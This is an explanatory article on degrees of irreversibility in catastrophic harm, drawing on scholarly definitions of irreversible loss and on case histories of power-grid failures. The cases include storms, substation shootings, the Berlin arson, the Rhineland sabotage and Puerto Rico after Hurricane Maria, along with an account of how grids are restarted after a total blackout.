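# Degrees of irreversibility in catastrophic harm, from infrastructure attacks to extinction

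## What does it mean for a catastrophe to be irreversible?

An irreversible harm is, roughly, one that nobody can undo. People who study catastrophic risks (pandemics, nuclear war, attacks on power grids, misuse of artificial intelligence) care about irreversibility because it separates disasters that a society repairs from those that permanently determine its future. A disaster's size alone does not determine whether it is irreversible. Institutions can be working again within weeks of an event that kills thousands of people, and some permanent losses involve no deaths at all.

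If a storm brings down a city's power lines in the evening, repair crews may have the electricity back on by morning. Some food spoils and some shops lose a day's trade, but the electricity supply is what it was before. The dodo died out in the seventeenth century, and no amount of money or labour has brought it back. Most catastrophes that worry people lie somewhere between these two cases, and placing them requires a more exact definition of "irreversible".

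### Why the word is ambiguous

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because the past can't be changed. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis in the afternoon instead of working and can never get those hours back. By that standard, even an overnight blackout is irreversible, since the city will never have had light that evening. Whether the blackout counts as irreversible therefore depends on whether the loss is described as that evening's electricity, which is gone, or as the electricity supply, which is back. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, also warn of the opposite mistake. With unlimited time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would count as irreversible. A useful definition has to count some losses as irreversible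 but not all.

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two ideas in mind. One comes from economics and concerns the loss of future options. Felling an old forest today removes the choice of keeping it later, when people may know more about its worth, so some economists would pay a premium to keep such choices open. The other idea comes from ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. If a species of tiger dies out, paying its estimated value does not make up for the loss, because people never valued tigers in the way they value money. Sunstein associates the loss of options with climate change and the loss of something unique with extinction. A loss can be of one kind without being of the other. Money sunk into a specialised factory can't be recovered and spent elsewhere, even if the factory isn't unique. A burnt family letter is unique, but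 losing it removes very few options.

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the economist Verbruggen (2013) breaks irreversibility into three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether a substitute exists. In Pols and Romijn's strict version, a change is irreversible if it lasts a long time, is impossible or extremely costly to reverse, and destroys or impairs something that has no substitute. The blackout meets none of these conditions. The dodo's extinction easily meets the first two, and whether it meets the third depends on what one valued about dodos.

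Scholars disagree about whether a replacement can reverse a loss. Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does, so a replacement that does the same job largely reverses the loss. Pols and Romijn object that a definition based only on function overlooks things that people value for their own sake. Another large plant-eater might take over the Javan rhinoceros's role in its ecosystem, and engineers could rebuild the Eiffel Tower, but the rhinoceros and the original tower would still be gone. The objection hardly matters for a power grid, because people value transformers for what they do. It matters more for whole societies. If survivors of a global disaster built a technically advanced civilisation that kept none of today's languages or institutions, it would count as a recovery in terms of function, but people who care about identity might well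 disagree.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible can also depend on the timescale. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, and found that 74.7% of them never defined the term. They drew two senses from the articles. *Relative* irreversibility means that a change can't be reversed within a timescale that matters to people. A melted ice sheet, for example, may regrow, but only over many thousands of years. *Categorical* irreversibility means that no reversal is possible at all, as with extinction. However, Buhr and colleagues caution that some developers of "de-extinction" technology claim they will be able to bring lost species back. A claim of categorical irreversibility is therefore partly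 a claim about what technology will never do, and deserves some doubt.

Whether a harm is irreversible in the relative sense can depend entirely on the timescale chosen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used two definitions, both reproduced by Buhr and colleagues. Its fifth assessment report compared the time natural recovery takes with the time the damage took. Its sixth compared natural recovery with "the time scale of interest". Applied to a power grid, with repair crews in place of natural processes, the older definition would make nearly every blackout irreversible, because a grid can fail in seconds and needs hours to restart. The newer definition avoids this absurd result but doesn't specify how long the timescale should be. Among studies of climate tipping points, Buhr and colleagues found both a "political"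 horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

A change may be irreversible for one group and reversible for another. Pols and Romijn define a change as irreversible *for a party* if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, if the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and if the change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable (or creates something with no equivalent, such as nuclear waste). The party can be one person or all of humanity. If a village loses its water source, it may be unable to restore the supply, even though a coordinated international effort could. Pols and Romijn call such a change locally irreversible. They call a change universally irreversible when all of humanity could not reverse it, and their examples include the death of a language's last speaker.

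### How to measure recovery

For systems that provide a service, a simple curve makes the idea of recovery exact. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service that the system delivers at time t, with t = 0 at the moment the harm begins. Before that moment Q is 100%. The harm pushes Q down to some lowest value, Q_min, and repair raises it again. After the low point, the share of the lost service that is back at time t is

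R(t) = (Q(t) − Q_min) / (100% − Q_min).

The *recovery time* for a threshold x is the time from the start of the harm until R(t) reaches x and stays there. Staying there matters because a service can come back for an afternoon and then fail again.

Suppose a storm cuts off all 100,000 households in a district, and crews reconnect them as follows.

| Time since the storm | Households with power | Share of lost service back |
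|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 hours | 50,000 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 90,000 | 90% |
| 3 days | 99,000 | 99% |
| 10 days | 100,000 | 100% |

With a threshold of 90%, the recovery time is one day. With a threshold of 100%, it is ten days. Both figures are correct descriptions of the same storm, and a newspaper could truthfully print either. (Had only 40,000 households lost power, Q would have fallen to 60%, and the 90% threshold would have meant 96,000 households with power, since the threshold applies to the service that was lost.)

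Repairs to real grids show the same long tail. Dobson and Ekisheva (2022), in *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?*, analysed 352 events in North America between 2015 and 2021, each with at least ten outages on the high-voltage network. They measured from the first repair, which typically came about half an hour after the first failure. The median time to complete half of the restorations was 4.3 hours, compared with 39.2 hours for 90% and 69.1 hours for all of them. On average, 41% of the repair period fell between the second-to-last restoration and the last, and in the most extreme cases the last restoration came up to a year later.

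Dobson and Ekisheva advise against using the time to the last restoration because it varies greatly between events and can depend on a single difficult repair, such as a damaged line in the mountains in winter. They also counted pieces of equipment, not customers. A transmission network has spare routes, so restoring the last line may make no difference to anyone's power supply. The choice of what to count can change the curve as much as the choice of threshold. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) contains two curves for the same event, one for failed components and one for customers without power.

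The dodo's population fell to zero and stayed there, so R(t) never rises and there is no finite recovery time at any threshold. Some cases fall between the blackout and the dodo because the system recovers only partially. If R(t) levels off at 70%, the system has a recovery time for a threshold of 50% but none for a threshold of 90%. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for such cases by counting a loss as irreparable if something can be done about it but "it is not enough".

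### Three classes of harm

Reversibility comes in degrees. Verbruggen describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the end. Sunstein suspects that the reversible and the irreversible form a continuum, on which the question is how much reversal would cost. Any division into classes is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but three classes are enough for comparing catastrophes.

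*Recoverable harm* is harm after which the damaged system works again within about a year, meaning that it does its job for nearly everyone. A threshold of 90% captures this better than one of 100%. *Slow-recovery harm* takes years or decades to repair. *Permanent harm* is harm after which nobody can restore the lost system or future, and it corresponds to what Pols and Romijn call universal irreversibility. The one-year line between recoverable and slow-recovery harm is a convention, so it matters little whether a particular repair takes eleven months or fourteen. The distinction between slow-recovery and permanent harm matters more, and a claim that harm is permanent needs much stronger evidence than a long repair estimate. Harm that engineers expect to repair in ten years is slow-recovery harm, however severe it is.

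These classes apply to systems, and deaths need separate treatment because every death is permanent. Sunstein writes that if air pollution kills 200 people a year, those losses cannot be recovered. The same is true of a hospital patient who dies because the power failed. If deaths determined the class, any disaster with even one victim would count as permanent harm, and the classes could not distinguish between deadly disasters. We therefore need to record both how many people a catastrophe kills and what happens to the system they lived in. A blackout can kill hundreds of people even if the harm to the grid is recoverable, and a pandemic could kill millions in a society that works again a few years later.

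A harm's class therefore does not measure how bad it is. Losing a wisdom tooth, to use Sunstein's example, is irreversible but matters little. A recoverable harm that kills a very large number of people is far worse than the permanent loss of an obscure historical archive.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, meaning the range of good futures that people and their descendants could still bring about. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which extinction is only one way to bring about. On both definitions, people could survive an existential catastrophe, for instance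 under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow or after a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilt. Most permanent harms are not existential. The death of a language, for example, is permanent but leaves humanity's prospects largely as they were. Extinction fits both of Sunstein's conceptions of irreversibility, since it ends every human option and destroys something unique, and it is the only case in which the deaths are also the end of the system.

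### What decides the class

Four things do most of the work in deciding whether a harm is recoverable, slow to repair or permanent.

Pols and Romijn's condition about means covers both the means of repair a party still has after a disaster and those it can acquire. The first is its *surviving capacity*, which includes trained crews, working machines, records, money and people who know how the system ran. After an ordinary storm, almost all of this is intact. The second is *outside help*, which depends on the scale of the disaster. A damaged city can draw on the rest of its country, and a damaged country can draw on its neighbours. If the damage is worldwide, no undamaged place is left to send help, and the same broken equipment may take far longer to replace.

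*Replaceable parts* are Verbruggen's substitutability applied to components. A utility can get a wooden pole from its own yard the same night, but a large power transformer (a custom-built unit that changes voltage on the transmission grid) may have to come from a factory with a long queue of orders. No one can supply a replacement for an extinct animal. A system can be repaired only as quickly as its slowest essential part can be replaced, so a single scarce component can make recovery slow even when everything else is in stock.

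The remaining factor is whether the cause persists. Once a storm has passed, every repair brings recovery closer. A *persistent cause*, such as a spreading organism or an opponent who blocks repair, keeps doing damage after the attack. Tipping points in environmental science are a related pattern. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition in which change "becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold".

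Recovery takes longer when the cause of the damage persists. Suppose a district has lost all its power and crews can restore ten percentage points of service a day. With no further damage, they finish in ten days. If an attacker destroys enough equipment each day to cut service by eight points, the net gain is two points a day and the work takes fifty days. If the attacker cuts service by ten points a day, service doesn't improve while the attacks continue, but the damage is still not permanent because recovery can begin on the day they stop. A persistent cause produces permanent harm only if it never stops, or if it destroys the capacity to repair before it stops.

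That second possibility is more worrying because the repair rate is not fixed. Crews need fuel, telephones and food, which come from other systems that may be failing at the same time. Pols and Romijn describe the resulting spiral in communities, where a harm that damages a group's ability to recover makes the next harm more likely to damage it further.

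## How long have power grids taken to recover from past failures and attacks?

Power failures that hit a large region or a whole country happen once or twice a year on average, according to the engineer Keith Bell, quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Most end within days, but a few last for weeks, and Puerto Rico's grid took most of a year to recover from the hurricanes of 2017.

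The number of people who lose power in a blackout is a poor predictor of how long it will last. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (Kelly-Gorham, Hines and Dobson, 2019) treats a blackout's size and duration as separate dimensions. The European blackout of November 2006 cut off 15 million customers, but only for hours. Puerto Rico has far fewer customers, yet full restoration there took almost a year.

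The table below covers eleven events. Most of its recovery times run until 100% of customers had power again, because utilities tend to announce that moment. These times overstate how long a typical household waited. A "customer" is an account with the utility, so the number of people affected is usually two or three times the number of customers. The death figures are hard to compare across events because some are counts of individual deaths, others are statistical estimates, and those for storms include deaths unrelated to electricity.

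| Event | Cause | People affected | Physical damage | Recovery time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, January 1998 | Ice storm | About 1.4 million customers | About 1,000 steel towers, tens of thousands of poles | About a month | About 30 |
| Auckland, February 1998 | Failure of ageing cables | City centre, with some 74,000 workers and 6,000 residents | Four main supply cables | Five weeks | None reported |
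| North America, August 2003 | Lines touching trees, then a cascade | About 50 million people | Little | Hours to days | About 90 in New York City alone (estimate) |
| Western Europe, November 2006 | Planned disconnection of a line, then a cascade | 15 million customers | Little | About two hours | None reported |
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Gunfire at a substation | Almost nobody | 17 transformers | 27 days for the substation | None |
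| Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Hurricane Maria | The whole island, about 3.3 million people | Much of the network of lines and poles | About 11 months | 2,975 (estimate) |
| Texas, February 2021 | Extreme cold | Over 4.5 million homes and businesses | Frozen power plants and gas equipment | Up to about four days | 246 (state count for the storm) |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire at two substations | About 45,000 customers | Substation equipment | Four days | One |
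| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage collapse | Nearly 60 million people | Little | About 17 hours | At least seven reported |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Arson | 45,400 households, 2,200 businesses | High- and medium-voltage cables | Four and a half days | No official data |
| Rhineland, September 2026 | Sabotage | No consumers | Connections to power plants | None needed for consumers, about a week for the last plant unit | None reported |

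All eleven events are recoverable harm, though Puerto Rico comes close to the one-year line.

### Why some outages last hours and others weeks

When a power line or generator operates outside its safe limits, automatic switches disconnect it before it burns out. A chain of failures can therefore black out a large region and leave nearly all the equipment intact. In August 2003, as Kelly-Gorham and colleagues recount, power lines in the United States sagged into trees, and their loss set off a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people. Operators restored power over hours to days. They had to restart power plants and reconnect lines in a safe order, which is slow, but they had very little to rebuild.

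At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal went down completely. The last supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to UKERC. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises an expert panel's findings, traces the blackout to weak voltage control in Spain, which let voltages rise quickly as generators disconnected one after another. A smaller failure in Britain in August 2019 disconnected over a million customers and lasted less than an hour.

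In February 2021, cold weather in Texas froze power plants and the gas equipment that fed them, and operators deliberately cut off customers to save the grid from collapse. The outage ended after about four days, once the weather warmed and plants restarted. Four days without heating was still long enough to kill people, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to hypothermia.

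Power takes longer to restore when damage is widespread, because crews must replace each broken part. The Quebec ice storm brought down about a thousand steel towers and tens of thousands of wooden poles. Hydro-Québec, the province's utility, needed about a month to restore power to its last customers, even with help from the army and other utilities' crews. The parts were ordinary, but crews had to replace a great many of them across a large area in midwinter.

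Auckland's outage lasted slightly longer, although the damage was much smaller. Four main cables supplied the centre of New Zealand's largest city. One failed in January 1998 and another early in February, which put more load on the remaining two, and those failed on 19 and 20 February. No other route could carry enough power into the centre. The outage lasted five weeks, until the utility, Mercury Energy, finished an emergency overhead line. Many city centre workers spent that time in borrowed offices or at home.

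A grid can keep or restore power before damaged equipment is repaired. In April 2013, attackers fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose and disabled 17 transformers. Repairs took 27 days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2014, but the utility routed power around the site and avoided a major blackout. In 2006, a crane ship hit a power line over a river near Tokyo and cut off 1.39 million households. Power was back within about four hours, much too soon for the damaged crossing to have been rebuilt.

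Broken equipment causes a long outage only when no other machine or route for the electricity can replace it. Metcalf lost far more equipment than Auckland, but almost nobody in California noticed because the surrounding grid had other routes. Auckland's centre had none left.

Repair times also vary widely from one part to the next. Kelly-Gorham and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the repair time follows a bell curve, to records from a large transmission grid in the north-western United States between 1999 and 2012. With the spread they found (σ = 2.43), one line in twenty takes more than about 54 times as long to restore as the median line (e^(1.645 × 2.43) ≈ 54). Customers don't always have to wait for the slowest repairs. In one simulation, some customers lost power when two lines failed, but full service returned as soon as one line was restored.

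### Two attacks that did cut off customers

On 3 December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. Duke Energy, the local utility, repaired or replaced the equipment in four days. An 87-year-old woman died during the outage, and the state's medical examiner later ruled her death a homicide. The Metcalf attack was similar but had a different outcome because the Californian utility could reroute the power and Duke at first could not.

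Berlin's outage in January 2026 provides a more detailed recovery curve. Arsonists set fire to a group of power cables in the south-west of the city on the morning of 3 January. By 6:26 am about 45,400 households had lost power, according to city government figures given to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. Around 7,000 of them, or 15%, had been reconnected by 3:23 the next morning, 21 hours later, according to the timeline in *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) by Stromnetz Berlin, the local grid operator. Some 27,000 households, more than half of those affected, still had no power on the evening of 5 January, two and a half days after the attack.

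Power in Berlin was slower to start returning than it usually is after an outage because much of the area depended on the same few high-voltage cables. Crews quickly repaired the medium-voltage cables and temporarily rerouted power to some districts, but tens of thousands of households had to wait for the high-voltage repair.

Official accounts differ on when the outage ended. Wieland (2026), in *Großflächige Stromausfälle im Kontext von Hitzeereignissen*, gives a duration of 104 hours, which would put the end in the early afternoon of 7 January, and calls it the city's longest blackout since 1945. The city government told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that the whole area had power again from 8:30 that evening, about 110 hours after the failure. The difference of about six hours hardly matters for a comparison with Quebec, but it suggests that other recovery times in the table may also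 be uncertain by several hours.

The number of deaths is even less certain. When members of Berlin's state parliament asked how many people had died directly or indirectly because of the outage, the city government replied that it had no data. It did report more ambulance call-outs in the area, where crews faced dark stairwells and doorbells that didn't work. Without data, we can't tell whether anyone died because of the outage, and a small rise in deaths would be hard to detect in a population of this size.

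### Why Puerto Rico took eleven months

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and knocked out power to the whole island. Hurricane Irma had cut off about a million people two weeks earlier. Kelly-Gorham and colleagues list the long outage under Irma, but Maria did most of the damage. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, the public utility, declared the restoration essentially complete in August 2018, about 11 months after Maria.

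After Hurricane Maria, the last customers in Puerto Rico waited eleven months for power. A little over half of customers had it at the end of 2017, a hundred days after the storm, and more than nine in ten had it after six months. In April 2018, a contractor's excavator came too close to a transmission line and blacked out almost the whole island again for about a day. Service has to stay above the threshold to count as recovered, so even at a threshold of 90%, the recovery time extends past this second failure.

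The island's terrain added to the delay caused by the storm's damage. Most of the large power plants are on the south coast, while most of the people live in the north, around San Juan. The lines between them cross steep, forested mountains, where crews often needed helicopters to reach fallen towers.

The utility's finances made matters worse. It had entered a form of bankruptcy in July 2017 with about $9 billion of debt, after years of cutting staff and neglecting maintenance. Trees had grown close to the lines, and it had few spare parts. American utilities normally send each other crews after a storm under standing agreements, but Puerto Rico's utility didn't ask for help until the end of October. It had hired Whitefish Energy, a very small firm from Montana, under a contract worth up to $300 million, then cancelled it after a public outcry.

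Poles, wire and trucks also had to reach Puerto Rico by sea through ports the hurricane had damaged, and storms in Texas and Florida had already drawn on the same stocks. After Irma hit Florida that September, Florida Power & Light restored 4.4 million customers in about ten days, with thousands of outside workers who had driven in or were waiting before the storm arrived. Irma did less damage to Florida's grid than Maria did to Puerto Rico's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money and roads. But damage alone probably doesn't explain the difference between ten days and eleven months. Puerto Rico had little surviving capacity and received outside help late, both of which slow recovery.

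### How researchers estimated the deaths from Maria

For almost a year, the official death toll from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. The count depended largely on doctors noting on death certificates that the hurricane had played a part, and many had not been trained to do this. If a man with kidney disease died in November because his dialysis clinic had no power, the certificate would probably name only the kidney disease.

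Researchers avoid this problem by estimating *excess deaths*, the number of deaths that occurred minus the number that would have been normal for the period. This includes every death, regardless of the cause recorded on the certificate. The normal number is difficult to estimate, and it was unusually difficult in Puerto Rico because so many people left after the storm, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths.

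Suppose an island normally has 2,000 deaths a month, and 2,300 people die in the month after a storm. The excess is 300 deaths. But if 8% of the population has left, only 1,840 deaths would be normal, so the excess is 460, and an estimate that ignores the departures misses about a third of it.

George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018), commissioned by the island's government, estimated 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290. It used a statistical model that was fitted to death records from before the storm and allowed for age, sex and season. It also adjusted for a fall in population, estimated at about 8% by February 2018. The government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

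Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households instead of using the death register. They asked who had died and scaled the answers up to the whole island, which gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Newspapers repeated this number widely, but its confidence interval ran from 793 to 8,498 because the sample contained only a few dozen deaths. The university's model gives 2,098 for September to December. This is within the survey's interval, so the two results are compatible, but the model, which is based on the full register, is much more precise.

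Both estimates cover the hurricane as a whole and don't separate the deaths that a working grid would have prevented from those caused by floods, blocked roads or a lack of clean water. The survey suggests that power outages contributed to some deaths, since households attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care, and many of the interruptions involved power. By the end of 2017, households in the survey had gone an average of 84 days without electricity.

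Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, applied the same method to a shorter blackout. They compared deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the normal level and estimated about 90 extra, many more than officials had attributed to it at the time. Where the table reports few or no deaths, this may be because nobody has made such an estimate.

### The N-1 criterion and the Rhineland sabotage

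Operators plan a transmission grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit. Engineers call this the *N-1 criterion*, where N stands for all the elements in service. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines it as a rule that the remaining elements must be able to cope with the loss without breaching the system's security limits.

Suppose two lines supply a city that needs 100 MW. If each line can carry 100 MW, the city keeps its power when either one fails. If each can carry only 60 MW, the two lines can still meet demand on an ordinary day, with 50 MW on each. But when one fails, the other has to carry all 100 MW, and protective equipment soon disconnects it to prevent damage. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion therefore always runs with capacity that seems idle.

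The criterion covers one loss at a time, so operators need to restore the margin after that loss. Under the regulation, a grid is in the *alert state* when it is still working within its limits but could not withstand a further failure on its list of planned-for events. Auckland's supply was in much the same position in February 1998, when it was still running on two of its four cables but could not withstand the loss of another.

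German grid operators dealt with a much larger and more sudden loss at around 8 pm on 1 September 2026, when an incident near a substation in the Rhineland took five coal-fired generating units off the grid, according to the units' owner, RWE (2026). The units had a combined capacity of 4,200 MW and were supplying about 3,000 MW at the time. Amprion, which operates the regional transmission grid, said in *Ausfall von Kraftwerkszuleitungen im Rheinland* (2026) that the general power supply was never affected and that the system remained stable. Amprion considered outside interference very likely, and the police treated the incident as deliberate.

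The N-1 criterion alone doesn't fully explain this result, because five units are more than one element. Under the regulation, several simultaneous failures with a common cause are an *exceptional contingency*, and the Rhineland incident seems to fit that description. The grid withstood the loss because it had enough reserves. European operators keep generators and other sources ready to cover a sudden shortfall, and they size the fastest of these reserves for a *reference incident*, the largest sudden imbalance that the whole interconnected system must absorb. For continental Europe this is 3,000 MW, almost exactly what the five units were supplying. At full output, the units would have exceeded it by 1,200 MW. Other defences might still have prevented a blackout then, but the incident was closer to the design limit than the operator's calm statement suggests.

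The power plants took longer to recover than the grid. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Drei Kraftwerksblöcke laufen wieder* reported that three of the five units, with a combined 2,600 MW, were running again by the evening of the next day. RWE did not expect the last one back until the following week, because some components had to cool completely and others needed checks. Generating capacity therefore took about a week to recover, although homes did not lose electricity.

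Kelly-Gorham and colleagues simulated 10,000 outages on a standard test network with 39 connection points to measure how much the N-1 criterion helps. Nobody lost power in about 75% of the outages. When they added eight parallel lines and raised the limits on other lines until the network met the criterion, that share rose to about 91%. Most of the improvement came from eliminating small blackouts, and long and large blackouts made up a bigger part of the remaining risk. The model picks the failed lines at random, so it doesn't represent how an attacker would choose them.

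### What the record can't show

No rich country's national grid has had many key nodes destroyed at once in peacetime. Each attack in the table struck one or two places. Storms break thousands of components at once, but these are mostly poles, towers and wires, which utilities buy in bulk. Russia's wartime strikes on Ukraine come closer to a deliberate attempt to destroy a national grid.

The German sabotage of September 2026 went beyond the Rhineland attack. That same morning, short circuits on lines in Brandenburg, in the east of the country, temporarily shut down another coal-fired unit. The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026) reported that within a week the authorities had found 21 explosive devices near lines in Saxony, and that police detained a 48-year-old man on 8 September. Investigators had not yet established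 whether all the incidents were connected. The devices in Saxony did no damage, so the episode doesn't show what several successful attacks at once would do.

Experts who commented thought a long national blackout in Germany unlikely. Martin Braun, who directs a Fraunhofer institute for energy research, told The Insider that deliberate attacks could plausibly cause prolonged outages in individual regions, but that a nationwide blackout would require several backup systems to fail together. He said that whether the grid collapses depends on which elements fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at that moment, and not on losing a fixed number of megawatts or substations.

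In an earlier report by The Insider, Christian Rehtanz of the Technical University of Dortmund gave another reason for confidence. Europe's grid has split into separate sections several times, including in November 2006, and the sections kept running with only minor interruptions. He also argued that an attack large enough to cause a widespread outage would take so much effort that the authorities would probably detect it beforehand. That argument is weaker if a few people can prepare many attacks unnoticed, which the finds in Saxony make harder to dismiss.

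Statistics on ordinary failures contain little information about extreme ones. The curve that Kelly-Gorham and colleagues fitted to north-western American records implies that about three-quarters of transmission failures involve a single line and only about one in seventy involves ten or more. Estimates for much larger failures therefore depend on a few cases or on extending the curve past the data. Because most of the recorded failures were accidents or storm damage, the curve also can't predict how often people will attack.

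Every grid in the table could also get equipment and crews from undamaged places, although Puerto Rico did so late. This seems to matter because, according to Braun, damage that operators can bypass or fix quickly is very different from the destruction of major components that take a long time to replace. Metcalf is the only case in the table where an attack disabled many transformers, and the surrounding grid carried the load while crews repaired them.

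## How is a dead grid restarted, and what slows the restart?

Even when a blackout leaves the equipment intact, as in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators can't simply switch the power back on. Most large power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the turbine can turn. They normally get it from the grid. When the grid is dead, operators have to begin with the few generators that can start without outside electricity. Engineers call this a *black start*.

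### The steps of a black start

Generators that can start without power from the grid are typically hydroelectric plants or combustion turbines, according to *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026). Hydroelectric plants are suitable because a battery or small diesel engine can open their gates, and water turns the turbine as soon as they open.

Operators first split the dead network into sections by opening switches. If they left the switches closed, the first small generator would have to supply every appliance still switched on in the region, and it would shut down at once. They then use this generator to energise a chain of lines and transformers, called a *cranking path*, that leads to a larger power plant. The power it delivers starts the plant's machinery, much as a car battery cranks an engine. Long lines that carry little current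 raise the voltage, so operators have to connect some customers or special coils to hold it down.

A generator with a few customers around it forms an *island*, a small grid that runs on its own. Islands are fragile because supply has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current (normally 50 hertz, or cycles per second, in Europe) falls with them. Just after operators connect new customers, it falls at a rate of

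f₀ΔP / 2E hertz per second,

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the added demand in megawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines in megawatt-seconds.

Suppose an island has 500 MW of generators with 2,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. Connecting 20 MW of customers makes the frequency fall by 0.25 hertz per second. If the generators need two seconds to raise their output, the frequency falls to about 49.5 hertz, and the island survives. Connecting 100 MW at once would take it to about 47.5 hertz. Spain's grid automatically disconnects customers in six steps as the frequency falls, the last at 48 hertz, according to the government's inquiry into the 2025 blackout, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*. With those settings, the island would cut off customers again and might collapse. On a grid fifty times larger, connecting the same 100 MW would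 lower the frequency by only about 0.05 hertz.

Reconnecting customers in larger blocks is therefore faster but puts the whole island at risk. Large batteries could help because they can correct an imbalance very quickly, but according to *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*, grid operators' current restart plans either leave them out or don't consider them explicitly.

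The size of a block is also hard to predict. Customers use more power just after an outage than they did before it, an effect called *cold load pickup*. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) attributes it to a brief inrush of current and a longer rise in demand. If 1,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt electric heater that runs a third of the time, they normally need about 1 MW for heating. After a cold night without power, every heater switches on at once and the homes need 3 MW. At that ratio, an operator who planned for a 20 MW block could face 60 MW of demand.

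When two islands are stable, operators join them. Before closing the switch, they have to match the islands' voltages and frequencies and wait until the two alternating currents rise and fall together. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the currents drift in and out of step every ten seconds, so the switch can close safely only for a short moment in each ten-second cycle. Closing it at the wrong moment sends a surge through the generators that can damage them. The combined island is harder to disturb, so operators can reconnect customers in bigger blocks.

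### The Iberian restart of April 2025

Spain's restart plan divides the mainland into seven zones. It relies on hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and on the lines to France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. La Moncloa reported these main stages:

| Time (Spain) | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches Hernani, in the Basque Country |
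| 13:04 | Power from Morocco reaches the south |
| 13:07 | The first 31 MW of demand is back, at Irun on the French border |
| 13:35 | Power from France reaches Vic, in Catalonia |
| About 14:34 | The southern island restarts after an unplanned disconnection |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first thermal generating unit joins |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands |
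| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal for the first time |
| 22:30 to 23:30 | About half of demand is back |
| 07:00 next day | 99.95% of demand is back |

Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, a trade publication summarising the factual report by ENTSO-E's expert panel. The Spanish government describes three main islands (Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south) and three more that grew from hydroelectric plants in the north and west, though its timeline mentions others. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a separate island.

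Several of the islands had trouble starting. The southern one was running on power from Morocco when an unexpected disconnection shut it down, and operators had to restart it about an hour and a half after the first power arrived. Power Peak Digest also mentions failed first attempts at black starts and some lines that disconnected repeatedly. Some plants legally required to start on their own couldn't do so stably and joined only once power reached them from another island. La Moncloa says this slowed the construction of the grid's "skeleton".

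*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that France supplied about 700 MW within minutes of reconnecting to Catalonia and later up to 2 GW. It gives 900 MW for Morocco, while La Moncloa records 100 MW at first and gives no later total. Both figures could be right if Morocco raised its supply during the afternoon. All three main islands began with a connection to a neighbouring grid that still had power, which means much of the Spanish restart wasn't a black start in the strict sense.

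Portugal began restarting its grid without power from Spain, which arrived only after six hours. Its operator, REN, started a 990 MW gas plant, Tapada do Outeiro, to supply the north and used the 159 MW hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode in the south. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored by 00:22 Spanish time, almost four hours before Spain's.

Spain's main electrical islands had all been joined by 19:53, a little over seven hours after the collapse, but the country needed another eleven hours to bring back nearly all demand. Part of the delay came from power plants, which returned gradually. Thirteen thermal units were running at 21:20, 21 at 23:32 and 31 at 03:09. Linnert and colleagues estimate that gas plants, which had been producing about 5 GW before the blackout, rose to about 12 GW during the recovery. Nuclear plants supplied no power. The four units that had been running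 shut down safely, and emergency generators kept their cooling systems going.

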